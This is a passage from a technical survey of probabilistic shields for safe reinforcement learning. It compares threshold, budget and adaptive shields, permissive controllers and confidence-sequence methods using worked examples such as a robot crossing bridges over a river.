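where s₀ is the initial state. The reason is that each action raises the expected value of the lowest risk by exactly its extra risk, and at the end of the run the lowest risk is either 1 or 0. A threshold limits each term of the sum but not the number of terms, so the risk of a run with H steps can be as high as risk(s₀) + Hθ. The designers could compensate by setting θ to p/H, which is 0.0025 for the 20 states. The risk of a run would then stay within 0.05, but the shield would block every risky action, although the robot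 could afford one.

When no action is below the threshold and the fallback rule applies, the limit θ does not hold even for single actions. The margin κ determines how much additional risk the shield allows. For a benchmark in which a boat drifts towards a waterfall, Galesloot and colleagues list κ as 0.05 in one table and 0.5 in another. With κ = 0.5, the fallback would block very few actions.

The original probabilistic shields of Jansen and colleagues have a similar weakness. They compare an action's risk with that of the safest action in the same state, so they also don't account for risk taken in earlier states. Heck and colleagues tested a version with an additive margin on models with known probabilities. In a power-management model, where the agent must serve requests before its battery runs out, they set a limit of 0.01. The shield blocked none of a reward-seeking agent's actions,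 and the violation probability was 0.479.

### Why no shield can be both safe and maximally permissive

Ideally, a shield would keep every agent within the limit and never interfere with an agent that is already within it. For a limit of zero, a shield can do both by blocking every action that could lead to a violation, however improbable. For limits strictly between 0 and 1, Heck and colleagues use a five-state counterexample to prove that some environments have no such shield.

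In terms of the river, the five states are a starting point, a north landing, a south landing, the far bank and the river itself. From the start, the robot drifts to either landing with equal probability. Each landing has a sound bridge, which always holds, and a broken one, from which the robot always falls. The limit is p = 0.5. Consider three policies:

| Policy | At the north landing | At the south landing | Risk of a run |
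|---|---|---|---|
| A | Broken bridge | Sound bridge | 0.5 |
| B | Sound bridge | Broken bridge | 0.5 |
| C | Broken bridge | Broken bridge | 1 |

Suppose the robot reaches the north landing and chooses the broken bridge. If the shield blocks this choice, it interferes with policy A, which is within the limit. If the shield allows it, it must block the broken bridge at the south landing to keep policy C from passing unchanged, but that interferes with policy B. The shield has information only about the landing the robot has reached, while the risk of a run depends on what the robot would have done at the other landing.

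A shield must therefore make an assumption about the branches it does not observe. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible on all other branches. It adds up the extra risks along the observed path, each weighted by the probability of getting that far, and allows an action as long as the total stays within p − risk(s₀). It never blocks a policy that is within the limit. However, it also allows policy C, because at each landing the broken bridge adds 0.5 · 1 to the total, which just fits within p − risk(s₀).

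The pessimistic shield assumes the riskiest possible behaviour on every path except the one observed. It allows a risky action only after the agent has been safe enough on the observed path to keep the risk of the whole run within the limit under that assumption. This guarantees that the risk stays within the limit, but in the example the shield blocks both broken bridges. In most of the experiments it was hardly more permissive than a shield with a limit of zero.

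What Heck and colleagues call saturated shields fall between these two. A saturated shield guarantees the limit, and no safe shield allows everything it allows and more. The river example has infinitely many, one for each q between 0 and 1. Each lets the robot take the north landing's broken bridge with probability at most q and the south landing's with probability at most 1 − q, so the total risk is at most 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5. None of these shields allows everything that another one does, so the choice depends on which risks are worth the most to the agent.

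Saturated shields always exist, although the general proof uses the axiom of choice and gives no algorithm. Heck and colleagues build towards one step by step. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, go through a log of the agent's choices, and add each choice if the riskiest policy the enlarged shield allows is still within the limit. The order matters, because adding a risky but unimportant choice early in the log can leave too little of the limit for an important one later. In a drone-delivery model with a limit of 0.2, the resulting shield allowed about 66% of a reward-seeking agent's choices at a violation probability of 0.200. The starting shield allowed about 21%. All these constructions assume known transition probabilities.

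### Permissive controllers

A simpler way to limit the risk of a run is to fix a list of allowed actions for each state in advance and to check the whole list at once. Such a list is a permissive controller if every policy that keeps to it satisfies the specification. On an interval model, the check uses the equation

W(s) = max over listed actions a of max over allowed P of Σ P(s′) · W(s′).

W differs from the worst-case risk only in that the agent takes the riskiest listed action instead of the safest one. If W(s₀) ≤ p and the intervals contain the true probabilities, no policy that takes only listed actions can exceed the limit p in the real environment.

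Huynh and colleagues look for the longest list of allowed state-action pairs that meets the risk constraints. They give every pair a variable that is 1 if the list includes the pair and 0 otherwise, and maximise the sum of these variables under those constraints. This is a mixed-integer linear program, for which commercial solvers exist. Their guarantee formally covers deterministic, memoryless policies, but it extends to all others because, for given transition probabilities, at least one of the riskiest policies a list allows is deterministic and memoryless.

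The constraints have to hold for the least favourable distribution of every state-action pair. One of the two encodings writes out every corner of each set of distributions, and the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of next states. The other uses a dual linear program instead, which grows only linearly. For an aircraft-avoidance model with 640 states, the dual encoding reduced the constraints from 2.8 million to about 60,000 and the computing time from 145 seconds to 4. Computing time is still hard to predict. A vehicle-navigation model with 567 states took more than 40 minutes with either encoding, while a warehouse model with 11,012 states took at most three seconds. In states with a choice, the lists kept between 67% and almost 100% of the available actions.

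These controllers keep no memory of the run. In the 20-state example with p = 0.05, a list can include only one risky action, since two would give a risk of 1 − 0.951², or about 0.096. There are 20 such lists, all equally long, and the program chooses among them arbitrarily. If it picks the risky action in the twelfth state and that action turns out to be useless, the agent cannot take a risk elsewhere instead. Huynh and colleagues mention that designers can weight the pairs by importance, but the weights must be known before the agent starts to learn.

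*Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (Reed and Lahijanian, 2024) also builds a list of allowed actions, for systems with continuous states such as satellites. The method learns a model of the system's one-step behaviour from data, divides the state space into cells, and treats the cells as the states of an interval MDP. The algorithm starts with all actions and computes the risk of each, assuming the system takes the riskiest remaining actions afterwards. It removes every action whose risk reaches the threshold p and recalculates, repeating until the list stops changing. If a state would lose all its actions, the algorithm keeps the safest one, and the guarantee does not cover runs that start in that state.

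This rule is stricter than necessary because it applies the limit in every state, not only at the start. Suppose a run has a 1% chance of reaching a state where the only useful action has a risk of 0.5. The action adds at most 0.005 to the risk of the run, but the algorithm removes it when p = 0.05.

Reed and Lahijanian also claim that their algorithm keeps the maximal set of safe policies, which is false. Suppose p is again 0.05 and there are three states in a row, each with a safe action and a risky one. The risky actions have fall probabilities of 0.01, 0.045 and 0.03. In the second round, the first risky action appears to have a risk of 0.01 + 0.99 · 0.045, or about 0.055, and the second a risk of 0.045 + 0.955 · 0.03, or about 0.074. Both exceed p, so the algorithm removes both actions. Without the second, the first would have a risk of only 0.01 + 0.99 · 0.03, or about 0.040, and could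 be allowed, but the algorithm never restores an action. The list it returns is still safe.

### The budget shield

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues avoid fixing the risks in advance by letting the shield track how much violation probability the agent may still spend. The budget y starts at p. In each state, the agent submits an action a together with a vector v, which assigns a budget v(s′) to every possible next state. The agent may also randomise over several such pairs. By their Definition 7, the shield accepts the submission if

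average over the submitted pairs (a, v) of [ max over allowed P of Σ P(s′) · v(s′) ] ≤ y.

When the environment moves to a state s′, the new budget is v(s′). Each v(s′) must lie between β(s′) and 1, where β is the inductive upper bound on the worst-case risk. β equals 1 in an unsafe state, so the agent must assign a budget of 1 to every outcome that violates the specification.

In the 20-state example with p = 0.05 and known probabilities, a robot that takes the risky action in the first state must assign a budget of 1 to a fall. The budget v for the next state must then satisfy 0.049 · 1 + 0.951 · v ≤ 0.05, so v is at most about 0.001. Taking the risky action again with certainty would need a budget of 0.049, so the robot may take it only with a probability of about 2%. If the robot takes the safe action first, it keeps the full 0.05 for later.

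The first part of Theorem 1 of Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues guarantees that the agent always has an allowed action. Its budget is always at least β(s), so it can choose the safest action and assign β(s′) to each next state, which satisfies the condition by the definition of an inductive bound. The shield therefore requires only that β(s₀) ≤ p, not that every state have an action with risk below a fixed threshold. Pac-Man can still reach a state where he is trapped between two ghosts and the risk is 0.60, but only if he has already assigned that state a budget of at least 0.60.

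The second part of the theorem is that no policy the shield accepts can exceed the limit. The condition ensures that the expected budget never rises from one step to the next, whatever distribution the adversary picks from the set. The budget starts at p and equals 1 once a violation has occurred, so a violation probability above p would eventually raise the expected budget above p, which the condition rules out.

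This proof concerns the interval model. By Theorem 3, the limit also holds in the real environment if the learned sets contain the true probabilities, so the budget shield satisfies premise 5.

The table below compares what each rule allows in the 20 states when the agent does not randomise and p and θ are both 0.05.

| Rule | Risky actions allowed in one run | Limits the risk of a run in general? |
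|---|---|---|
| Threshold shield | All 20 | No |
| Optimistic shield | One, in any state | No |
| Pessimistic shield | One, in the last state | Yes |
| List by Huynh and colleagues | One, in a state fixed in advance | Yes |
| List by Reed and Lahijanian | One, in the last state | Yes |
| Budget shield | One, in any state | Yes |

The pessimistic shield allows a risky action only in the last state because it counts every remaining risk as taken, and two remaining risks already amount to 0.096. The optimistic shield permits the same actions as the budget shield here, but it can fail to limit the total risk when the robot chooses at random. Suppose the robot tosses a coin to decide whether to take the risky action in the first state, then takes the risky action in the second state either way. The total risk is about 0.072. The budget shield rejects this, but the optimistic shield treats the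 two outcomes of the coin as separate branches and allows it.

When the probabilities are estimated, the shield assumes the worst case. If the interval for each fall probability extends 0.01 on either side of 0.049, the shield counts the risk of a risky action as up to 0.059, which exceeds the whole limit of 0.05. The robot can then take such an action with a probability of only about 85%. Its true risk is about 0.042, so 0.008 of the limit goes unused for lack of data.

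The limit applies to the risk calculated at the start of a run, and the risk during the run can be far higher. For example, the robot may randomly choose to take all 20 risky actions in 7.9% of its runs and none in the others. The average risk is 0.079 · 0.63, or about 0.05, so the budget shield accepts the policy. However, the robot falls in 63% of the runs with risky actions. Designers who also want to limit the risk from every state reached during a run need an additional rule, such as the one by Reed and Lahijanian.

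### How the budget shield can be optimal despite the impossibility proof

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues also prove that their shield is optimal for the robust model. If β is the exact worst-case risk, then for every safe policy there is an accepted policy that behaves the same way. This seems to contradict Heck and colleagues' result that a safe shield must sometimes interfere with a safe policy.

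The two results concern different kinds of shield. In the setting of Heck and colleagues, the shield sees only the history and the agent's choice of action. At the starting point of the river example, policies A and B both drift and are indistinguishable. Under the budget shield, the agent must also declare how it divides its budget of 0.5 between the landings, subject to

0.5 · v(north) + 0.5 · v(south) ≤ 0.5.

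An agent that follows policy A declares a budget of 1 for the north landing and 0 for the south one, and an agent that follows policy B declares the reverse. Each can then carry out its policy. Policy C would need a budget of 1 at both landings, which violates the condition. The declaration gives the shield information about the other branch, which the shield lacks in the impossibility proof.

A finished agent that only outputs actions cannot use this advantage, because someone else has to choose its budgets. If a fixed rule chooses them, the result is again a shield that sees only histories and actions, so the impossibility proof applies.

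The implementation by Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues is partly of this kind. The agent learns which actions to choose and with what probabilities, but a heuristic sets the budgets. The heuristic adds the same margin to β(s′) for every next state, up to a maximum of 1, and makes this margin as large as the condition allows. It also uses the same budgets for all the actions the agent randomises among.

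In the river example, the heuristic gives both landings a budget of 0.5, so at each landing the robot can take the broken bridge with a probability of at most 0.5. Suppose the reward function does not account for safety and gives 10 points for the broken bridge at the north landing, 1 point for the one at the south landing, and nothing for the sound bridges. Policy A earns 5 points on average, while the best policy under the heuristic earns 0.5 · 0.5 · 10 + 0.5 · 0.5 · 1 = 2.75 points. The limit on violations still holds, but the optimality theorems assume that the agent divides the budget freely.

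### Where the shield loses reward

When the designers know neither the exact worst-case risk nor the true transition probabilities, the shield may reduce the agent's reward. Theorem 2 bounds this loss on the robust model. Theorem 4 compares the best policy under the shield with the best safe policy in the real environment, where the loss has three sources.

One is the inexact calculation of the worst-case risk. Let g be the largest difference between β and the exact value. A policy that only just meets the limit may then need a budget of p + g. The agent can make room by tossing a weighted coin at the start, which tells it to follow this policy or the safest one. The safest policy needs only β(s₀), so the coin must choose it with probability

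g / (g + p − β(s₀)).

With p = 0.05, β(s₀) = 0.03 and g = 0.001, this probability is about 4.8%. If the total reward of a run always lies between −B and B, the expected loss is at most 2B times this probability. More computing time reduces g without any new data.

The second source is the difference between the learned sets and the true probabilities. Let d be the largest amount of probability that must be moved to turn a true distribution into one from its learned set, and let H be an upper limit on the expected number of steps until the outcome of a run is settled. A policy whose risk in the real environment equals the limit p may have a risk of up to p + dH under the worst model in the learned sets. The remedy is again a coin toss, this time between that policy and a safer one whose worst-case risk is p − m, for some margin m. The coin selects the safer policy with probability dH/(m +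 dH), which falls to zero as the sample grows and the sets shrink around the true values.

For rewards discounted by a factor γ at each step, Theorem 4 has a version that does not require H. The agent follows the desired policy for T steps and then switches to the policy with the lowest worst-case risk. This switch is the third source of loss, which is at most a fraction γᵀ of the range of possible rewards, or about 6% for γ = 0.95 and T = 55. A later switch reduces this loss but increases the model error Td, so the bound uses the T that best balances the two. The bound also includes the largest difference in any state between the lowest worst-case risk and the true lowest risk.

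Theorem 4 shows that the loss disappears in the limit, but its numerical bounds are very loose. Suppose the robot in the 20-state example earns one point for each risky action. With known probabilities and p = 0.05, it can take 0.05/0.049, or about 1.02, risky actions per run on average. With intervals that extend 0.01 on either side, the best policy that the shield accepts sets out to take all 20 risky actions in about 7.1% of runs and none in the others. This gives an average of about 0.92, so the robot loses about 0.10 points. The theorem's bound, with B = 20, H = 20, d = 0.01 and m = 0.05, is

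2 · 20 · 0.2/(0.05 + 0.2) = 32 points,

which is more than any policy could earn. Even with d = 0.0001, the bound is about 1.5 points and still exceeds the whole reward. The general limit on H that Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues give, which runs to billions of steps for small models, would make the bound useless at any realistic sample size.

Both optimality theorems also assume that the history of the shield's simplified model determines the full history, which is trivially true if the model leaves nothing out. This assumption fails in the data-buffer benchmark, where the shield's model includes the danger level and the time but not the buffer level, which changes at random. The best safe policy might take risks only when the buffer is empty. To follow it, the agent would have to reserve more budget for an empty buffer than for a full one, but the shield assigns the same budget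 to both. The limit on violations does not depend on the assumption, so the shield is still safe in this benchmark, but neither theorem limits how much reward the agent loses by using it.

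## When the shielded agent collects its own data

Premise 6, that the intervals remain valid given how the data were collected, is much harder to meet when the agent collects its own data. A simulator can supply a fixed number of samples for every state-action pair before the agent starts to learn, but in the agent's own runs the number of samples depends on the outcomes. The designers also recompute the intervals as data arrive, and may stop collecting data as soon as an action looks safe. The agent seldom samples the actions that the shield blocks, so their intervals stay wide. Better statistical methods can account for the random counts and repeated calculations, but they cannot make up for the missing samples of blocked actions.

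### Sample counts that depend on the outcomes

Suppose a step along a ledge succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was, and the robot tries again until it succeeds. Every run contains exactly one successful step. If the designers record one run with N attempts, the observed success rate is 1/N. Over many such records, this rate averages ln 2, or about 0.69, although the true probability is 0.5. The designers fixed the number of runs in advance and computed the estimate once, but the number of attempts was still random. If a successful step takes the robot to safety, the error makes the ledge look safer than it is.

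The bias shrinks with more runs, but the proofs for Hoeffding and Clopper-Pearson intervals assume a fixed N, so they do not cover data whose sample size is not fixed in advance. Learning adds to the problem because an agent penalized for a fall soon turns to other actions. If the agent happens to fall in its first few attempts at a bridge, that bridge is left with few trials and a high observed fall rate, while a bridge it happens to cross safely at first gets more trials.

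### Recomputing an interval until it looks safe

Kueffner and colleagues describe a process with a single uncertain step, which leads either towards a target or to a dead end. A program estimates the probability of success, computes an interval for it, and collects more samples until the interval is narrow enough. The interval's guarantee applies only when the sample count is fixed in advance, but here the final count depends on the data.

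With Hoeffding's interval, this stopping rule does no harm as long as the interval is not cut off at 0 or 1, because its width depends only on N. The obvious rule for a shield, collecting samples until the upper end of the interval for the fall probability drops below the limit, is more dangerous. Suppose the narrow bridge's true fall probability is exactly 0.10 and the limit is p = 0.10. Any interval with an upper end below 0.10 then misses the true value, so the designers would stop sampling only when the interval is wrong.

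A wrong interval is certain to turn up eventually. The law of the iterated logarithm describes the largest errors that an observed frequency makes as N grows. Again and again, the error comes close to

√( 2P(1 − P) · ln ln N / N ).

The half-width of an ordinary interval is at most a constant divided by √N. Since ln ln N grows without limit, the error exceeds the half-width infinitely often. Kueffner and colleagues generalize this in their Lemma 1 to intervals that always contain the observed frequency and whose greatest width shrinks at the best possible rate. These include Hoeffding, empirical Bernstein and Clopper-Pearson intervals. For small enough error probabilities, some value of P gives zero probability that every interval in the infinite series is correct.

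That certainty matters only at enormous sample counts, because ln ln N grows extremely slowly. For P = 0.5 and τ = 0.0125, the formula above reaches Hoeffding's half-width only at about 10⁶⁹ samples. But the chance of at least one miss rises above the nominal value much sooner. If an interval misses 5% of the time at any one large sample count, and the designers check it after each of ten equal batches, it misses at least once in about 19% of data sets. With 50 batches, this rises to about 32%.

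Kueffner and colleagues find this mistake in the correctness proofs of six earlier papers, including the one by Suilen and colleagues that introduced linearly updating intervals for learned MDPs. The proofs reuse the whole error allowance in every round of sampling. Kueffner and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that such a procedure with Clopper-Pearson intervals misses its stated confidence for certain settings. With Hoeffding's interval, they could not find a case in which an existing program failed reliably, because that interval is much wider than necessary. Designers who replace it with a tighter interval lose the extra width that may have been preventing failures.

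### Dividing the allowance among planned updates

The simplest fix is a further union bound, taken over the updates. For each state-action pair, the designers choose in advance the sample counts at which they will recompute the interval, and give the i-th calculation a share of τ. Shares of τ/(i(i + 1)) work for an unlimited number of updates because they add up to τ. This follows from 1/(i(i + 1)) = 1/i − 1/(i + 1), which makes all but the first term of the sum cancel.

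The table shows how many times more samples Hoeffding's interval needs to match the width of an interval calculated once, with the whole of τ = 0.0125.

| Share for the i-th update | At update 10 | At update 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of a known total (10 or 100) | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| τ/(i(i + 1)) | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| τ/2ⁱ | 2.4 | 14.7 |

Halving the share each time can keep the intervals from shrinking below a fixed width. If the designers recompute after every 100 crossings, Hoeffding's half-width never falls below about 0.059. For a bridge where 5% of crossings end in a fall, the upper end of the interval then stays above 0.10, and the shield blocks the bridge forever. Kueffner and colleagues call the method of Ashok and colleagues the only sound earlier one they know of. That method also halves the share each time, but it doubles the size of each batch, which lets the intervals keep shrinking.

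The schedule must be based on visits to each state-action pair. Updating after every 1,000 runs doesn't meet this requirement, because the number of visits to a pair in 1,000 runs is random, as in the ledge example. The designers can instead recompute a pair's interval when its count reaches 100, 200, 400 and so on, and use the latest interval whenever they update the shield. They can also intersect all the pair's intervals so far, since with probability at least 1 − τ they are all correct.

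### Confidence sequences

A planned schedule leaves gaps in which new samples have no effect. A confidence sequence removes these gaps by providing an interval for every sample count, with probability at least 1 − τ that all the intervals contain the true value. Dividing τ among the sample counts would also give this guarantee, but it counts the risk of failure after 1,000 and 1,001 samples separately, even though the two intervals are almost the same.

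A better construction applies the test behind the likelihood-ratio set to a single transition. It amounts to a bet against each candidate value q of the fall probability. The bettor starts with a stake of 1 and uses the earlier crossings to predict a fall probability u for the next one. A fall multiplies the stake by u/q, and a safe crossing multiplies it by (1 − u)/(1 − q). If q is the true fall probability, the expected factor is

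q · u/q + (1 − q) · (1 − u)/(1 − q) = 1,

so the bet is fair whatever the prediction. A non-negative quantity that starts at 1 and has this property is called a test martingale. Ville's inequality limits the chance that it ever reaches 1/τ to at most τ. To see why, imagine that the bettor stops on reaching 1/τ. The expected stake is still at most 1, so the probability of reaching 1/τ, multiplied by 1/τ, cannot exceed 1.

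The confidence sequence consists of all candidates against which the stake has not passed 1/τ. One of the versions tested by Kueffner and colleagues treats every fall probability as equally plausible at the start and predicts u = (k + 1)/(N + 2) after k falls in N crossings. The rule then takes a simple form: keep q as long as

Pr(exactly k falls in N crossings, if the fall probability is q) ≥ τ/(N + 1).

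For the bridge record of 5 falls in 100 trials, the upper end is about 0.18, compared with 0.13 for Clopper-Pearson and 0.21 for Hoeffding. If falls stay at 5%, the upper end drops below 0.10 after about 480 trials, compared with about 220 for Clopper-Pearson and 1,016 for Hoeffding. Designers who want to check after every crossing therefore need about twice as many trials as Clopper-Pearson requires, but fewer than half as many as a single Hoeffding calculation. The starting assumption affects only the width of the interval, because the bet is fair for any prediction.

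However, an implementation has to smooth the prediction so that it is never zero. One formula from Kueffner and colleagues uses the plain observed frequency as the prediction, which gives a fall probability of 0 after one safe crossing. The first fall then multiplies the stake against every candidate by zero. No candidate can be ruled out after that, so the intervals remain valid but useless.

Intervals that are valid at all counts together are also valid when the count is random. The outcomes of all future crossings can be pictured as entries on a tape, with the robot reading the next entry each time it tries the bridge. How much of the tape it reads depends on the agent's learning, the shield and when the designers decide to stop. With probability at least 1 − τ, the interval is correct for every initial stretch of the tape, including the one the robot has read. Kueffner and colleagues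 also prove the converse, that a method valid under every stopping rule must be valid at all counts together. One possible rule is to stop at the first wrong interval, and a method is valid under that rule only if a wrong interval is unlikely to occur anywhere in the series.

### How many samples confidence sequences save

Kueffner and colleagues first compared the methods on single distributions with between 2 and 50 possible next states. For each kind of distribution, they generated 20 examples, drew 100,000 samples from each, and measured how precisely each method bounded the average of 40 random sets of values for the next states. They used a baseline Clopper-Pearson calculation that applies the whole permitted error probability at a single sample count. The likelihood-ratio set for the whole distribution was always among the best methods and was sometimes more precise than the baseline,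 because it does not estimate each transition separately.

In the main experiment, the programs estimated the probability of reaching a target in benchmark MDPs, including Pac-Man and several communication protocols. They could sample whole runs from the initial state and chose actions that currently looked best for reaching the target. Each result is an average over ten repetitions of at most two minutes each. On average, the method of Ashok and colleagues needed 50 times as many samples as the best method for each model, which is the 50-fold saving reported in the abstract. No single method achieved that saving, since even the likelihood-ratio set needed 1.3 times as many samples as the best method. Both figures are geometric averages, so dividing 50 by 1.3 gives the saving from the likelihood-ratio set, about 38-fold.

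The confidence sequences account for only part of this difference. Kueffner and colleagues tested a variant with much the same statistics as the older method but much smaller batches and a different way of choosing actions. It scored 22, compared with 50 for the older method. The best variant that still sampled and solved in separate rounds, which used Clopper-Pearson intervals and a better division of the allowance, scored 5.9. The remaining gap reflects both the tighter statistics and the ability to use each new sample immediately to direct the next run.

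### Replacing the shield between runs and during a run

With a confidence sequence for each state-action pair, the designers can compute a new shield before every run. Let shield j be the one for run j, built from the runs before it. The guarantee becomes

With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds simultaneously for every j and every policy π that shield j allows: the violation probability of π is at most p.

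The outcomes of run j are still independent of the data used to build shield j, so the argument from correct intervals to a safe run still holds. It might not hold if the shield changed during the run.

Heck and colleagues show that the danger exists even when the probabilities are known exactly, using shields that they extend one choice at a time. If the shield grows only between runs, it blocks a new choice the first time and may allow it from the next run on, and every run stays within the limit. Updating the shield at every step would avoid blocking choices that it is about to accept, but doing so can let unsafe policies through, even though each shield along the way is safe (Lemma 11).

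The river with two equally likely landings and a limit of 0.5 illustrates the problem. Suppose the robot reaches the north landing and chooses the broken bridge. Adding this choice to the original shield gives a risk of 0.5, so the update accepts it. If the robot had drifted south, the update would have started from the same original shield and accepted the broken bridge there. A robot that always chooses the broken bridge is therefore allowed to take it at either landing, and it falls in every run. Each enlarged shield is safe on its own, but which one applies depends on where the robot happens to land.

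A budget shield can be updated during a run if the remaining budget carries over. The expected budget cannot rise at the next step as long as the intervals in use contain the true probabilities. But the shield then depends partly on data from the same run, so the guarantee no longer gives separate bounds p and δ, only a bound of p + δ on the run's violation probability.

### Actions that the shield keeps the agent from trying

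Confidence sequences make every interval trustworthy, but some intervals are still very wide. If the robot has crossed the wide bridge three times without a fall, the shield cannot rule out a high fall probability, so it blocks the bridge. The robot then collects no more crossings, and the bridge stays blocked even though it is the safer of the two. When a shield wrongly allows an action, the agent tries it, and the falls soon appear in the data and correct the estimate. Over time, a shield that learns only from permitted actions therefore tends to correct its excessive optimism but not its excessive caution.

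Brorholt and colleagues face this difficulty because their agent learns from real runs. The agent has the transition graph but not the probabilities. Kueffner and colleagues avoid the difficulty because their programs are designed to explore unsafe states.

Before the first run, their algorithm computes a shield without any recorded transitions. The agent then learns by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of the expected reward of each action in each state. At each step, with probability 0.95, the agent takes the best action that the shield allows. Otherwise, it picks at random from all actions, including blocked ones. The algorithm counts every transition, and after every 1,000 runs it re-estimates the model and replaces the shield.

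The random choices prevent starvation, in which the agent eventually stops trying anything new once the shield has found one acceptable route. This happened when Brorholt and colleagues restricted the random choices to permitted actions, and in two of the five test environments it kept the agent from discovering better routes. Because unrestricted random choices can bypass the shield, no limit on the violation probability applies during training. In a run of 100 steps, the chance that at least one choice bypasses the shield is above 99%, although some of those choices will be harmless.

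The shield is a threshold shield with θ = 0.05, a horizon of 100 steps and a fallback margin of κ = 0.01. The model comes from a smoothed point estimate, Hoeffding intervals with δ = 0.1, or linearly updating intervals, which are the default. With either kind of interval, the shield can use the worst case (robust) or the best case (optimistic).

The Hoeffding version has no guarantee that covers the whole of training. In a training session of 10,000 runs, the algorithm computes one shield without data and nine with data. Each of the nine uses the full error probability δ = 0.1, so the union bound gives a joint confidence of only 1 − 9 · 0.1, or 10%. The true figure may be much higher, since successive intervals share most of their data. But even the 10% would require a fixed number of visits at each update and intervals centred on the observed frequency, and the algorithm satisfies neither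 condition. In a model with 4,000 transitions, dividing δ among the nine updates would require only about 20% more samples to keep the intervals equally narrow.

### What the adaptive shield achieved

Brorholt and colleagues tested 21 configurations and repeated each one 100 times. In the aircraft environment, the agent must keep its vertical distance from another plane that changes altitude at random. In the antlion environment, an ant must walk around a predator and is more likely to slip towards it the closer it gets. The sinkhole environment has several goals and several holes. At the crossroads, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a risk of slipping into an unsafe state, then follows its road for 100 steps. In the gravity environment, the agent must visit checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing into the well.

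The table gives the average probability that the final policy produces an unsafe run, for the default shield and for shorter and longer delays between updates. Each probability was computed exactly after training.

| Environment | States | Unsafe runs, update every 250 runs | Every 1,000 runs (default) | Every 2,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1,665 | 12.9% | 8.3% | 7.0% |
| Antlion | 400 | 9.7% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
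| Sinkholes | 400 | 5.4% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Crossroads | 202 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gravity | 2,000 | 0.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |

The benefit is clearest at the crossroads and near the gravity well. Despite a penalty for violations, agents without a shield ended up with unsafe runs 40.1% of the time at the crossroads and 99.2% of the time near the gravity well. A shield computed from the true probabilities reduced the rate near the gravity well to 4.5%, and the adaptive shield did about as well without using those probabilities. The two shields also allowed similar numbers of violations during training in most environments.

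In the aircraft environment, however, the default rate of 8.3% is well above the 5% threshold. This is consistent with the method's stated properties, since a threshold shield does not limit the risk of a whole run and linearly updating intervals have no guarantee. Users therefore cannot treat θ as a guarantee about the final policy.

More frequent updates led to more violations in the aircraft, antlion and sinkhole environments. In the antlion environment they also cut the average reward from 5.3 to −10.7. Near the gravity well, updating every 250 runs removed the violations, but the agent appears to have largely stopped pursuing the checkpoints, since its reward was −2.3. Brorholt and colleagues conclude that no single delay suits all environments. One plausible reason is that an early update uses very little data, and the agent's later experience then depends on which actions that data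 happened to favour.

The lookahead horizon mattered even more in some cases. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, the agent at the crossroads chose the risky road and 40.1% of its runs were unsafe, the same as without a shield. With 100 steps or more, the rate was zero. Near the gravity well, lengthening the horizon from 6 to 200 steps reduced the rate from 47.1% to 1.5%, but it also lowered the average reward from 24.6 to 1.2.

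### Why a robust shield was sometimes less safe

In the aircraft environment, Brorholt and colleagues found that a robust shield did not produce safer policies than an optimistic one, even though it uses the highest risk that the data allow. The agent first finds an imperfect route and uses it often. The intervals along that route shrink, so it looks safer than alternatives with little data. The shield then keeps the agent on that route, even if a safer one exists.

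The two bridges show how this can happen. Suppose the narrow bridge has a true fall probability of 0.08, and the robot has fallen 80 times in 1,000 crossings. It has crossed the wide bridge five times without a fall. With linearly updating intervals that start from almost the whole range, a single update gives these results:

| Bridge | True fall probability | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
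| Narrow | 0.08 | 0.079 | 0.089 |
| Wide | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.667 |

Neither upper end is below θ = 0.05, so the robust shield falls back on the action that looks safest and allows only the narrow bridge. The optimistic shield compares the lower ends with θ and allows only the wide bridge, which is in fact eight times safer. If the wide bridge were the dangerous one, the optimistic shield would still send the robot there, and the danger would become clear only through falls. With the default delay, the shield could keep allowing the bridge for up to 1,000 runs, although the agent might have no better choice even with the penalty for falling.

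The smoothed point estimate had a related problem. In one training session in the antlion environment, the agent almost never left the area around its start. Smoothing adds nine imaginary observations of each outcome, so an untried action seems to lead to its bad outcomes about as often as to its good ones.

The fallback rule also means that a robust shield may offer very little protection at the start. Without data, both bridges have a worst-case risk of almost 1. Neither meets the threshold, but each is within κ of the other, so the shield allows both.

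### What can be guaranteed before the first sample

If the designers know only the transition graph, any action that might lead to a violation could do so with a probability close to 1. To guarantee a useful limit on the probability of a violation, the shield can therefore allow only actions after which the agent can still avoid every violation, as the original non-probabilistic shields did. To allow more actions safely, the designers need to know more than the graph.

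One way to explore without a shield and still guarantee the risk limit is to mix exploration with a policy the operator already trusts. Suppose the operator can steer the robot across the river by a slow route with a known risk of at most 0.02 per run, and the limit is p = 0.10. At the start of each run, a weighted coin decides whether the robot explores freely or follows the slow route. Even if exploration always ended in a fall, the total risk would stay within the limit as long as the robot explored in no more than about 8% of runs. This method is slow, because collecting the 480 crossings that a confidence sequence needs to clear the narrow bridge for use would take about 5,900 runs.

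Data collected before the agent's first run can serve the same purpose. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build the shield from simulator samples before the agent starts to learn, which avoids both random counts and repeated calculations. A log of past runs also avoids the repeated calculations, but its counts are still random because the ledge example applies to old runs too.

A third possibility is to learn about dangerous actions from similar harmless ones. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, compare this to a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet above the ground. Their algorithm receives an initial set of state-action pairs that are known to be safe, and in which the agent can move around without leaving the set. It also receives a table of analogies, which lists the corresponding next states for any two state-action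 pairs and gives an upper bound on the sum of the absolute differences between their distributions. Samples from harmless pairs then narrow the intervals for similar dangerous ones.

The agent computes the most rewarding route that its data do not rule out. If the whole route lies in the set of state-action pairs it knows to be safe, the agent follows it. Otherwise it samples pairs inside the safe set that are analogous to pairs just outside it along that route. It adds a new pair to the set only after establishing a safe way back, so that it cannot get stuck. This directs exploration towards actions that matter for the reward, instead of enlarging the safe set in all directions.

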